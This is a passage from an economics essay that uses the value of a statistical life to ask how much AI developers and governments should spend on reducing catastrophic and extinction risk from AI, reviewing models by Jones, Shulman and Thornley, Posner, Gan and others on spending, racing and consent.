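where H is the harm in billions of dollars. With H at 14,200, the right amount is $2.65 billion, which leaves a risk of 1 in 14,200. But a company worth $2 trillion cannot lose more than $2 trillion. If it considers only its own losses, H is 2,000, and it spends $0.69 billion and leaves a risk of 1 in 2,000. It spends about a quarter of the right amount and leaves seven times the risk. A company worth $1 trillion or less would have no financial reason to spend anything.

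Competition adds to the problem. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company that slows down alone loses its position without stopping the others, and each can tell itself that it is safer than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share-offering documents of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to mean that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add that, other things being equal, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy a dangerous system.

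A single threshold also directs safety money to where it saves the most lives, as it does among government agencies. Governments can seldom move money between public roads and private projects, but they don't need to if everyone keeps spending on safety until saving another life would cost more than the threshold. The threshold also limits what a developer must spend, so it would not require anything like the British reactor filters.

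### The arithmetic of catastrophe

The calculation is the same for a catastrophe as for a car crash: the probability of the event times the number of deaths it would cause times $14.2 million.

| Risk removed | Expected deaths prevented | Worth at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100 chance of killing 1,000 people | 10 | $142 million |
| 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 5 million people | 500 | $7.1 billion |
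| One-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans | 340 | $4.8 billion |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |

Each sum is the most that removing that risk could be worth. A developer that can remove the first risk for $10 million would have to spend $10 million, and one that can only halve it would have to spend at most $71 million.

The fourth sum is $14,200 per American for cutting each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. That is about the largest reduction the EPA's own rules achieve, so the VSL is still close to its normal range. By the same multiplication, removing a 1-in-100 chance of killing everyone would be worth $48 trillion, or $142,000 per person. US GDP is about $31 trillion a year, and most people could not pay $142,000, so at this level the multiplication no longer reflects what people would pay.

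The table also counts only Americans. Someone who applied the American figure to everyone could justify spending up to $114 billion to eliminate a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive.

Even fairly low estimates of the danger lead to large sums. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated a 0.73% chance that by 2050 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Specialists put the chance at 5%. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* calculates what it would be worth to the United States to reduce the risk by a hundredth, from the superforecasters' 0.73% to about 0.72%. With a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3%, the reduction would be worth up to $8.4 billion. With a VSL of $14.2 million, it would be worth about $17 billion.

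### What developers spend now

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. At the value of a statistical life that regulators use, removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American is worth about six weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing, and removing a 1-in-1,000 chance is worth about six times those commitments.

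Spending on safety is much smaller and harder to measure. The grants listed by funder in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. These totals exclude spending by governments and AI companies. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

The companies publish little about their safety budgets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week, July 13 to 20. If all of Anthropic's computing went to research, 6% of it would cost about $2.4 billion a year. The true amount is lower because much of the computing serves customers, though safety researchers' salaries would add to the total. Published papers don't reveal safety's share of research either because, as a commenter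 on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* points out, the leading companies don't publish most of their language model work. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) makes a rough estimate from staffing and compares the investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

The threshold easily justifies spending on this scale. The $1.8 billion of grants would meet it by removing a 1-in-2.7-million chance of killing all Americans. To be justified, an extra $10 billion a year would have to remove a further 1-in-480,000 chance each year, and nobody has measured how much risk that sum would remove.

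### Jones's model of national spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a country should spend on reducing that risk. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP in responding to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones concedes that nobody thinks the 4% was exactly right. But many experts believe that the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19 was.

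His model has one representative person, who receives an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or does not. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c during the period, V is the utility of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. More spending lowers both c and δ(x). At the best level of spending, the two effects balance:

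u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. This is the same exchange of money for survival that defines the VSL, except that here the fall in risk depends on how much everyone spends.

Jones rearranges the condition to show what drives the answer. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, then

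s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life / one year's consumption)

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is about 180, because a life worth $10 million equals roughly 180 years of average American consumption at $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

In the full model, Jones assumes that part of the risk can never be removed and that the rest shrinks exponentially as spending rises.

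| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The value of life falls from 180 to about 122 years of consumption by the time the risk arrives, because people will be ten years older and because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. With the baseline inputs, the condition for the best share of GDP becomes

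e^(6.93s) = 4.2 × (1 − s)²

The left side grows with s because each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side shrinks because people who have already given up a lot of consumption are hurt more by each further cut. The two sides are equal when s is 0.158, so optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and half a percentage point of the remaining risk is impossible to remove.

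Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

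He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges above. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. The recommendation was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share with no recommended spending fell to 12.8%.

The zeros come from combinations of a small risk and ineffective spending. Jones shows that the model recommends spending nothing when, approximately,

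ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the risk arrives, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6, and the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the total risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the model would imply no spending. If spending were five times less effective, or the removable share of the risk were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the model would again imply no spending.

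### A problem with the units

Jones's percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life in his model. The representative person gives up 15.8% of $56,000, or about $8,800 a year, for ten years to lower her risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That $88,000 total works out to about $27 million per expected death prevented, which a regulator would reject as too expensive.

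The same conflict appears in W. Eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's income, yet in the model, 158% of a year's income is spent to eliminate two-thirds of it.

The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it cost only one year's worth. Correcting this removes T from the condition for spending nothing. Spending one year's GDP eliminates half of a loss worth 0.6 years of income, a benefit of only 0.3 years. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns about 42 cents. Optimal spending in the corrected model is therefore zero with Jones's baseline inputs and, by a rough recalculation, in more than four-fifths of his simulations.

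Large spending can still be right, because the baseline uses low estimates of both the risk and the effectiveness of safety work. In the baseline, halving the removable risk takes a full year's GDP, about $31 trillion. If it took $1 trillion, the recommended spending in the corrected model would be a little over 1% of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk were 5%, the lower of the two median answers that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the recommended spending would be about 8% of GDP a year with the other inputs unchanged.

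Jones told Gilson he could not say exactly what the right number is, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His suggested minimum of 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the grants expected for 2026. That conclusion can still hold after the correction, but it then depends on believing that safety work is far more effective than the baseline assumes, or that the danger is greater.

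With or without the correction, the model calculates how much a nation should spend, not a firm. Its representative person pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit, and it includes no companies, profits or competitors. It also assumes that AI will be developed, whereas other models address whether to build it at all. Dividing 1% of GDP by the number of companies would not show how much one developer should spend. Jones's minimum is nearly eight times what Anthropic spends on computing, and some of the most useful measures, such as vaccines against engineered viruses, could not be carried out by any AI company alone.

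A developer would instead apply the $14.2 million threshold to each safety measure it could take. The total cost could be a small or very large part of its budget, depending on how dangerous the project is and how cheaply the developer can make it safer.

Jones briefly addresses the companies at the end of his paper. He writes that their actions have "huge externalities" and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some change could make people better off without making anyone worse off. He raises the possibility of taxing the specialized chips that AI runs on and using the revenue for safety research.

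### Catastrophe without future generations

Much of the writing on human extinction relies on longtermism, the view that what happens to people in the distant future matters a great deal morally. If humanity might last for millions of years, extinction would prevent an enormous number of lives, and almost any amount of spending would be justified to make it slightly less likely. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not act on this argument, because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

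Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary benefit-cost analysis justifies spending much more to prevent global catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of at least one such catastrophe over the next century at about 17%. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years.

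They then price a package of measures for the US government, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. The whole package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

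1. A catastrophe that kills five billion out of at most nine billion people gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
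4. If the government pays all the costs at once and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes even on these cautious assumptions. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, which exceeds the cost. At $14.2 million per life, the total benefit would be $1.3 trillion.

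The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar without deriving it from evidence. They claim that, across a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. It would break even at 1 in 1,600 using their cautious values, and at about 1 in 3,300 using $14.2 million. The argument has some room for error, but it would fail if the package were a tenth as effective as they think.

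Their case for the pandemic measures, which account for most of the cost, has a firmer basis. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. No record of past disasters supports a similar calculation for AI, but the AI part of the package would cost only up to $10 billion over the decade. With a VSL of $14.2 million and the same 7% discount rate, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 130,000.

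Shulman and Thornley write about governments, which can tax everyone who benefits. By their cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. A private developer is in a weaker position than any single country because it pays for its own safety measures and receives only a small part of the benefit. If the risk already exists, as with a natural pandemic, that is a good reason for governments to pay. But if the developer's own project creates the risk, safety measures are part of the project's cost, and a project that cannot cover them may be worth less than the harm it threatens.

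## Does the figure hold for risks that are very large, imposed on others and uncertain?

Most of the evidence for the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from workers who accept an annual risk of death of about 1 in 25,000 for higher pay. Nobody has asked the people endangered by a private project that could kill millions to accept that risk, which may be far larger or far smaller for each of them, and everyone they know might die with them. Experts' estimates of the probability may also differ by a factor of thousands. Some of these differences make $14.2 million per expected death look too high, and others make it look too low. The figure is more reliable for choosing a project's safety measures than for deciding whether the project should go ahead.

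### Large risks

At $14.2 million per expected death, avoiding a 10% risk of death is worth $1.42 million to each person who faces it, more than most Americans own. Willingness to pay to avoid a risk and willingness to accept payment for bearing it are nearly equal when the risk is small, but not when it is this large.

An example shows how fast they separate. Suppose a woman has w = $2 million, counting everything she owns and everything she will earn. Money is worth nothing to her if she dies. If she lives, her utility is w^a, where a is 0.141, the value that gives her a VSL of $14.2 million. The most she would pay to remove an existing risk p is the sum P that solves

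(w − P)^a = (1 − p) × w^a

and the least she would take to bear a new risk p is the sum A that solves

(1 − p) × (w + A)^a = w^a

| Risk of death | Risk × $14.2 million | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | $142 | $142 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,200 | $14,160 | $14,260 |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | $138,000 | $148,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.42 million | $1.05 million | $2.23 million |
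| 1 in 2 | $7.1 million | $1.99 million | $272 million |

Multiplying the risk by the VSL works well for this woman up to a risk of about 1 in 100. It would stop working well at a smaller risk for someone who could not borrow against future earnings. Hammitt calibrated the standard model to evidence on how the VSL changes with income and thought the payments it predicted for large risk reductions were implausibly high.

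Which column applies depends on whether people already face the risk. They already live with the risk of an asteroid strike, so the relevant amount is what they would pay to remove it. A developer's project creates a new risk for its neighbors, so the relevant amount is the compensation they would require to accept it. At a risk of 10%, the VSL understates that compensation by more than a third.

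This matters mainly for deciding whether to run the project. A single safety measure usually removes a small part of the risk, and one rate still works for small reductions. If the woman already faces a 10% risk, lowering it by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $1,580 to her. That equals $15.8 million per expected death prevented, only 11% above the Department of Transportation's figure.

### Tiny risks

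Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophes in 2004, thought the VSL was far too high for very improbable disasters. His example was a particle collider on Long Island that some people feared could destroy the Earth by creating a strange form of matter. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), an article about lawsuits against a later collider in Europe, goes through Posner's calculation.

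Posner began with a VSL of about $5 million from wage studies. He conjectured that what people will pay falls faster than the risk when the risk is minuscule, perhaps all the way to nothing, and so he cut the figure to $50,000. Multiplying by six billion people gave $300 trillion, which he doubled to allow for future generations and then discounted to $500 trillion. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, or 1 in a million altogether. The result, in present values, was

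$2.1 billion (benefits) − $1.7 billion (costs) − $0.5 billion (expected loss) = −$0.1 billion

so the collider might not be worth running.

Johnson objects that a life does not become less valuable because it is less likely to end. He gives the example of a peach that may carry lethal bacteria. Someone who eats a contaminated peach is just as dead whether the odds of contamination were one in a billion or one in three. He argues that people who care disproportionately little about tiny risks are being irrational, and that an analyst should not build this mistake into the calculation.

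At Posner's odds, the collider causes 6,000 expected deaths. Without counting future generations, the expected loss is $300 million if each death is valued at $50,000. At the usual VSL of $5 million, it is $30 billion, many times the cost of the whole collider.

Johnson has the better argument about tiny risks, because Posner's discount makes the value of safety depend on how an analyst divides up the risk. Removing a 1-in-1,000 risk in one step is worth $5,000 to a person with a VSL of $5 million. Removing it in a thousand steps of one in a million each, at a discounted $50,000 per life, is worth $50 in total. A developer could therefore put a low dollar value on almost any danger by splitting it into small enough pieces. Surveys don't support the discount either, because they tend to produce a higher VSL for smaller reductions in risk.

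But Johnson's principle leads to implausible conclusions when the risk is large. The VSL is a rate at which people trade money for safety, and the woman in the table has good reasons to use a different rate when her risk of death is 1 in 2. Posner himself noted that people might refuse any sum to take a risk that high.

Johnson also shows that small changes in the assumptions can reverse Posner's verdict. By valuing each life at $35,000 and raising the research benefits from $250 million a year to $350 million, Johnson turns the loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. (He appears to have left out the doubling for future generations. Including it reduces the gain to about $0.95 billion.) Treating extinction as an infinite loss is worse, because any probability above zero then makes the expected loss infinite. Physicists had described the danger from the European collider as "no risk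 of any significance whatsoever", and the expected loss would be zero if that meant a probability of zero but infinite if it meant one in a trillion.

### Whether extinction is more than the sum of the deaths

A 10% chance that all 340 million Americans die has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of 34 million, so using the VSL gives both the same value. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also treats them as equivalent, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He concedes that many people disagree, and that their view would justify more caution.

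*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that someone who cares only about her own consumption has no reason to distinguish her personal risk of death from the risk of extinction, and adds the two together. Most people are not this selfish, and the standard VSL formula accounts for this by including what a person gains from leaving money to her family. If her family dies too, she loses that gain, which makes dying worse for her and raises her VSL. An estimate based on deaths at work, where the worker's children survive, is therefore probably too low for extinction, even before counting future generations.

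Actual spending suggests the opposite. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones's later paper on safety spending, examines what the United States pays to avoid being hit by an asteroid. She adds the annual chance of an impact that could end civilization, about 1 in 700,000, to the chance that a smaller "city-killer" lands on American soil, about 1 in a million. The total is 2.4 in a million. NASA has been developing ways to deflect asteroids since 2015, and in 2022 it successfully changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the risk, at a cost of no more than $3 billion. Over ten years the calculation is

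0.000012 × 340 million = 4,080 expected deaths prevented

$3 billion / 4,080 = about $0.75 million per life

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that she takes from Jones, and about a nineteenth of the Department of Transportation's figure.

Her estimate could be too low or too high. She treats a city-killer as killing the whole population, and leaving those impacts out raises the result to about $1.2 million per life. Counting the benefits for more than ten years, or counting foreigners, would lower it. If the larger impacts would kill all eight billion people alive, the United States paid about $50,000 for each expected death it prevented.

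A low cost per life saved does not by itself show that people place a low value on life. The automatic braking rule cost about $1 million per death prevented, but that does not mean NHTSA values a life at that amount. The asteroid figure implies a low valuation only if the government could have bought more protection at a similar price and refused. There is some evidence that it did. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of the larger nearby asteroids by 2020, but at first provided hardly any money.

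Chevalier offers two explanations: people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether enough is being spent on such a small probability. The second fits her evidence better. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA should not do it. Whatever their citizens want, governments also have a reason to underspend, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects every other country for free. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. The asteroid budget is therefore weak evidence for a lower VSL, but good evidence that governments will not spend up to the VSL on their own.

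### Consent and compensation

People who live near a private laboratory receive nothing for the risk it creates, unlike a logger, who gets extra pay for a dangerous job and can quit. If the danger is global, they also cannot escape it by moving. Sunstein argues that willingness to pay is usually the right basis for the VSL in "easy cases", where the people protected by a rule also pay its whole cost. The laboratory's case is different because its developer pays for safety and the neighbors get the benefit. The neighbors' limited budgets are therefore no reason to protect them less.

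Wage studies may understate what an average bystander would demand, because the workers who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs. In experiments, willingness to accept was seven times willingness to pay. If that gap reflected settled preferences, the threshold for a newly created risk would be about $100 million per expected death instead of $14.2 million. However, workers who changed jobs showed no such gap. The experiments support a margin above the VSL, such as the British disproportion factor, but they do not show how large it should be.

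Compensation could partly replace consent. At the VSL, a developer whose project gave every American a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying would owe them $4.8 trillion. It would have to pay in advance, because an extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Even after a smaller disaster, American courts would not require full compensation. Johnson notes that the common law awards no damages for death itself. Someone who negligently and instantly kills a person with no family generally owes nothing.

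If every risk imposed without consent were forbidden, nobody could drive past a pedestrian. Governments permit such risks on behalf of their citizens, who can vote them out. That justification is incomplete for a global risk, because people in other countries have no vote. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that a few political leaders or company executives will probably decide whether to deploy the most advanced AI. They think these people's public conduct suggests an unusually high tolerance for existential risk. The VSL is based on an average person's attitude to danger, which a decision by a few unusually risk-tolerant people would not reflect.

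### Benefits to the people at risk

Bystanders may also gain from a project, and in the case of advanced AI some economists think they could gain enough to justify a large risk. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which the *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, compares a world that never adopts advanced AI with one that adopts it and faces a single, immediate chance of extinction. The highest acceptable chance is

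1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

In his main example, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on a VSL of about $10 million. The results depend heavily on risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
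|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion above 1, money can raise a person's utility only up to a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2, the average American is already at six-sevenths of that ceiling, so no income could make up for a risk above one-seventh. The limit of 7.1% is half of one-seventh because incomes would have grown anyway.

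The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones assumes a death rate of 1% a year and discounts the future by another 1%, so the value of a constant stream of utility is proportional to 1 / (1% + 1%). If AI halves the death rate, this becomes 1 / (1% + 0.5%). The first value is 75% of the second, so people would accept a risk of up to 25% for longer lives alone. Faster growth raises this limit to the figures in the last column.

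The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by AI would extend this to 1,400 years. Launching the AI then raises their life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 97%. This is a break-even point for life expectancy, and it ignores future generations. It also gives the 1,400th year as much weight as the first. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the limit to about 44%.

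Growiec and Prettner reach a very different result. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, yet the planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would go ahead only if it were at least 196 years away.

Growiec and Prettner's main case includes no fall in the death rate, and they acknowledge that including one would favor taking the gamble. This explains only part of why their limit is lower than Jones's, since his limits are much higher even without longer lives. The larger reason is that Growiec and Prettner's calculation puts a much higher value on life. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then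 worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. At Jones's figure of $40,000 for annual consumption, this is $17 million for each year, or nearly $700 million for 40 years. Nobody with a VSL that high would take a dangerous job for the extra pay that workers receive. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else in their calculation stays the same, their limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

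The VSL therefore does not imply the 0.28% limit. Jones's numbers are closer to the evidence on wages, but his high limits depend on a large medical benefit that nobody has yet observed and a choice between adopting AI immediately and never adopting it. If a developer can make the system safer by waiting, a 25% risk is a bad choice even for people who would accept it as a last resort.

The benefits of AI matter when a safety measure causes delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a month's delay would lead to about 2.6 million more deaths. If we count only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 3,100. The true break-even point is probably lower, because the people who die during the delay are mostly old, while extinction would kill people of every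 age. A measure that costs money but causes no delay loses none of these benefits, so a developer can't use them to justify refusing it, however large they are.

### Probabilities that experts dispute

The best estimates of the VSL differ by a factor of about three, while estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of almost ten thousand. Growiec and Prettner list published guesses from less than 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone. For the United States alone, removing a 0.01% risk would be worth $483 billion at the VSL. By the same calculation, removing a 10% risk would be worth a thousand times as much, which is more than the country could pay.

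Surveys of experts do not settle the matter. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that the best-known survey, with 2,778 respondents, has been criticized as biased. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, for example, objected that many of its questions took the perspective of people who already feared extinction.

The ordinary approach is to average the estimates, weighting each by how credible it seems, but high estimates then dominate the result. Someone who is 90% confident that a risk is 0.01% and gives a 10% chance to its being 10% should act on a probability of about 1%, a hundred times the number she thinks most likely. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever offers the highest estimate, so the weights need some justification beyond the fact that an expert gave the estimate.

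Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds beyond the dislike of risk itself. An ambiguity-averse decision-maker considers every plausible probability and picks the action with the best result in the worst case. It is hard to decide which probabilities count as plausible, and if one expert's 95% is included, it determines the decision whatever the other experts think. A milder version keeps the average probability and raises the VSL. Hammitt, in *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, thinks the VSL is plausibly larger for risks that are dreaded, catastrophic or ambiguous. An analyst should not use both a pessimistic probability and a higher VSL to account for the same uncertainty, because that would count it twice.

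The dispute often makes no difference for inexpensive safety measures. Suppose a measure would halve the risk, whatever its size. Even if the risk is only 0.01%, the measure would prevent 17,000 expected deaths in the United States and be worth up to $241 billion. LeCun and Yudkowsky could both approve a measure that costs $1 billion, provided they agreed that it worked. Their disagreement matters much more for deciding whether to build the system, or whether to adopt a measure that costs as much as the system.

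### Foreign lives

Because the VSL rises with income, poorer countries have lower figures. Chevalier puts European estimates at about half the American ones. For a country with a tenth of American income, the usual adjustment reduces the American figure of $14.2 million to $1.4 million if the VSL rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), $4.5 million if the elasticity is 0.5, and $450,000 if it is 1.5.

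The choice matters a great deal when most of the potential victims live abroad. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, 340 of them in the United States. If people elsewhere have a fifth of American income on average and the VSL rises in proportion to income, their average VSL is a fifth of the American one.

| Who counts, and at what value | Worth of removing the risk |
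|---|---|
| Americans only, at $14.2 million | $4.8 billion |
| Everyone, at national values | $27 billion |
| Everyone, at $14.2 million | $114 billion |

A lower value of a statistical life makes sense for a poor country when the country pays for its own safety. This reasoning doesn't apply when a foreign company creates the risk and pays for the precautions, because the lower value then saves the company a great deal of money without saving the victims any.

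If everyone faces the same risk, a developer can also value every life equally without using the full American figure. Valuing each death at the world average, which is $3.3 million on these assumptions, gives the same $27 billion as using separate national values. The world average is a defensible minimum for a global risk, but counting only Americans is not, because a bystander's nationality has no bearing on whether a company may endanger her.

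### Cheaper ways to save lives

The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends groups that save a life in poor countries for roughly $5,000. The $14.2 million that a developer would have to spend to prevent one expected death could instead save about 2,800 people, mostly from diseases such as malaria. By this comparison, even a measure that passes the VSL test may be a very poor use of money.

This objection is serious for a donor or government that could fund either cause, and they should judge AI safety by the charities' cost per life saved rather than by the VSL. At $5,000 per life, the charities could save 360,000 lives with the $1.8 billion of grants expected for AI safety in 2026. To do as well, the AI safety grants would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 22,000. That is a much harder test than the VSL, although some advocates of safety research believe the grants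 would pass it, and counting future generations would make it easier to pass. The best charities also could not keep saving lives at $5,000 each however much money they received.

The objection is much weaker when the money belongs to a developer whose own project creates the danger. If the developer skips a safety measure, the savings go to its shareholders or into more computers, and nothing obliges it to spend them on mosquito nets. Even if it donated the money, it would be treating its neighbors unfairly. A factory owner may not leave poison in a town's water and make up for it by saving more people elsewhere, because the people who drink the water have a claim against the owner that a gift to others does not satisfy.

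## How could a private developer be held to the threshold?

A developer could voluntarily buy every safety measure that costs less than $14.2 million per expected death prevented, but it would be paying mostly to protect other people. A $1 billion measure that prevents 100 expected deaths is worth $1.42 billion at the value of a statistical life (VSL). If the measure lowers the developer's own expected losses by only $100 million, the developer ends up $900 million worse off, while rivals who skip the measure can spend the money on getting ahead. Liability, taxes and limits on risk can each correct part of this problem, but the first American laws on advanced AI rely mainly on disclosure.

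### Rivals who do not follow

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies developing AI that can itself do AI research. Each chooses how much of its computing goes to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Going slower lowers the danger because safety research has longer to work. A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least

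N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. If the three decided together, they would accept the delay for 0.25 points, because one of them wins the prize at any speed and together they bear all of the industry's losses.

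In the model, three companies racing each other finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three extends the time to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. If only one company slows to the pace set by the rule, its rivals slow down a little and the chance falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three are bound.

The 75% is a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Gan also set κ so that racing companies would put half their computing into capability research, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. Even the common rule falls short of a test based on the VSL, because it maximizes the companies' combined value and leaves out everyone else's lives.

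Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without government. Their two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist. But the firms care only about profit. If their profits grew by 4% a year when both raced and by 2% when both kept pace with safety research, restraint would be more profitable only if racing carried at least a 2% annual risk of disaster. At a 1.5% annual risk, they would profit more by racing, even though this would mean 5.1 million expected deaths a year if the disaster killed all 340 million Americans.

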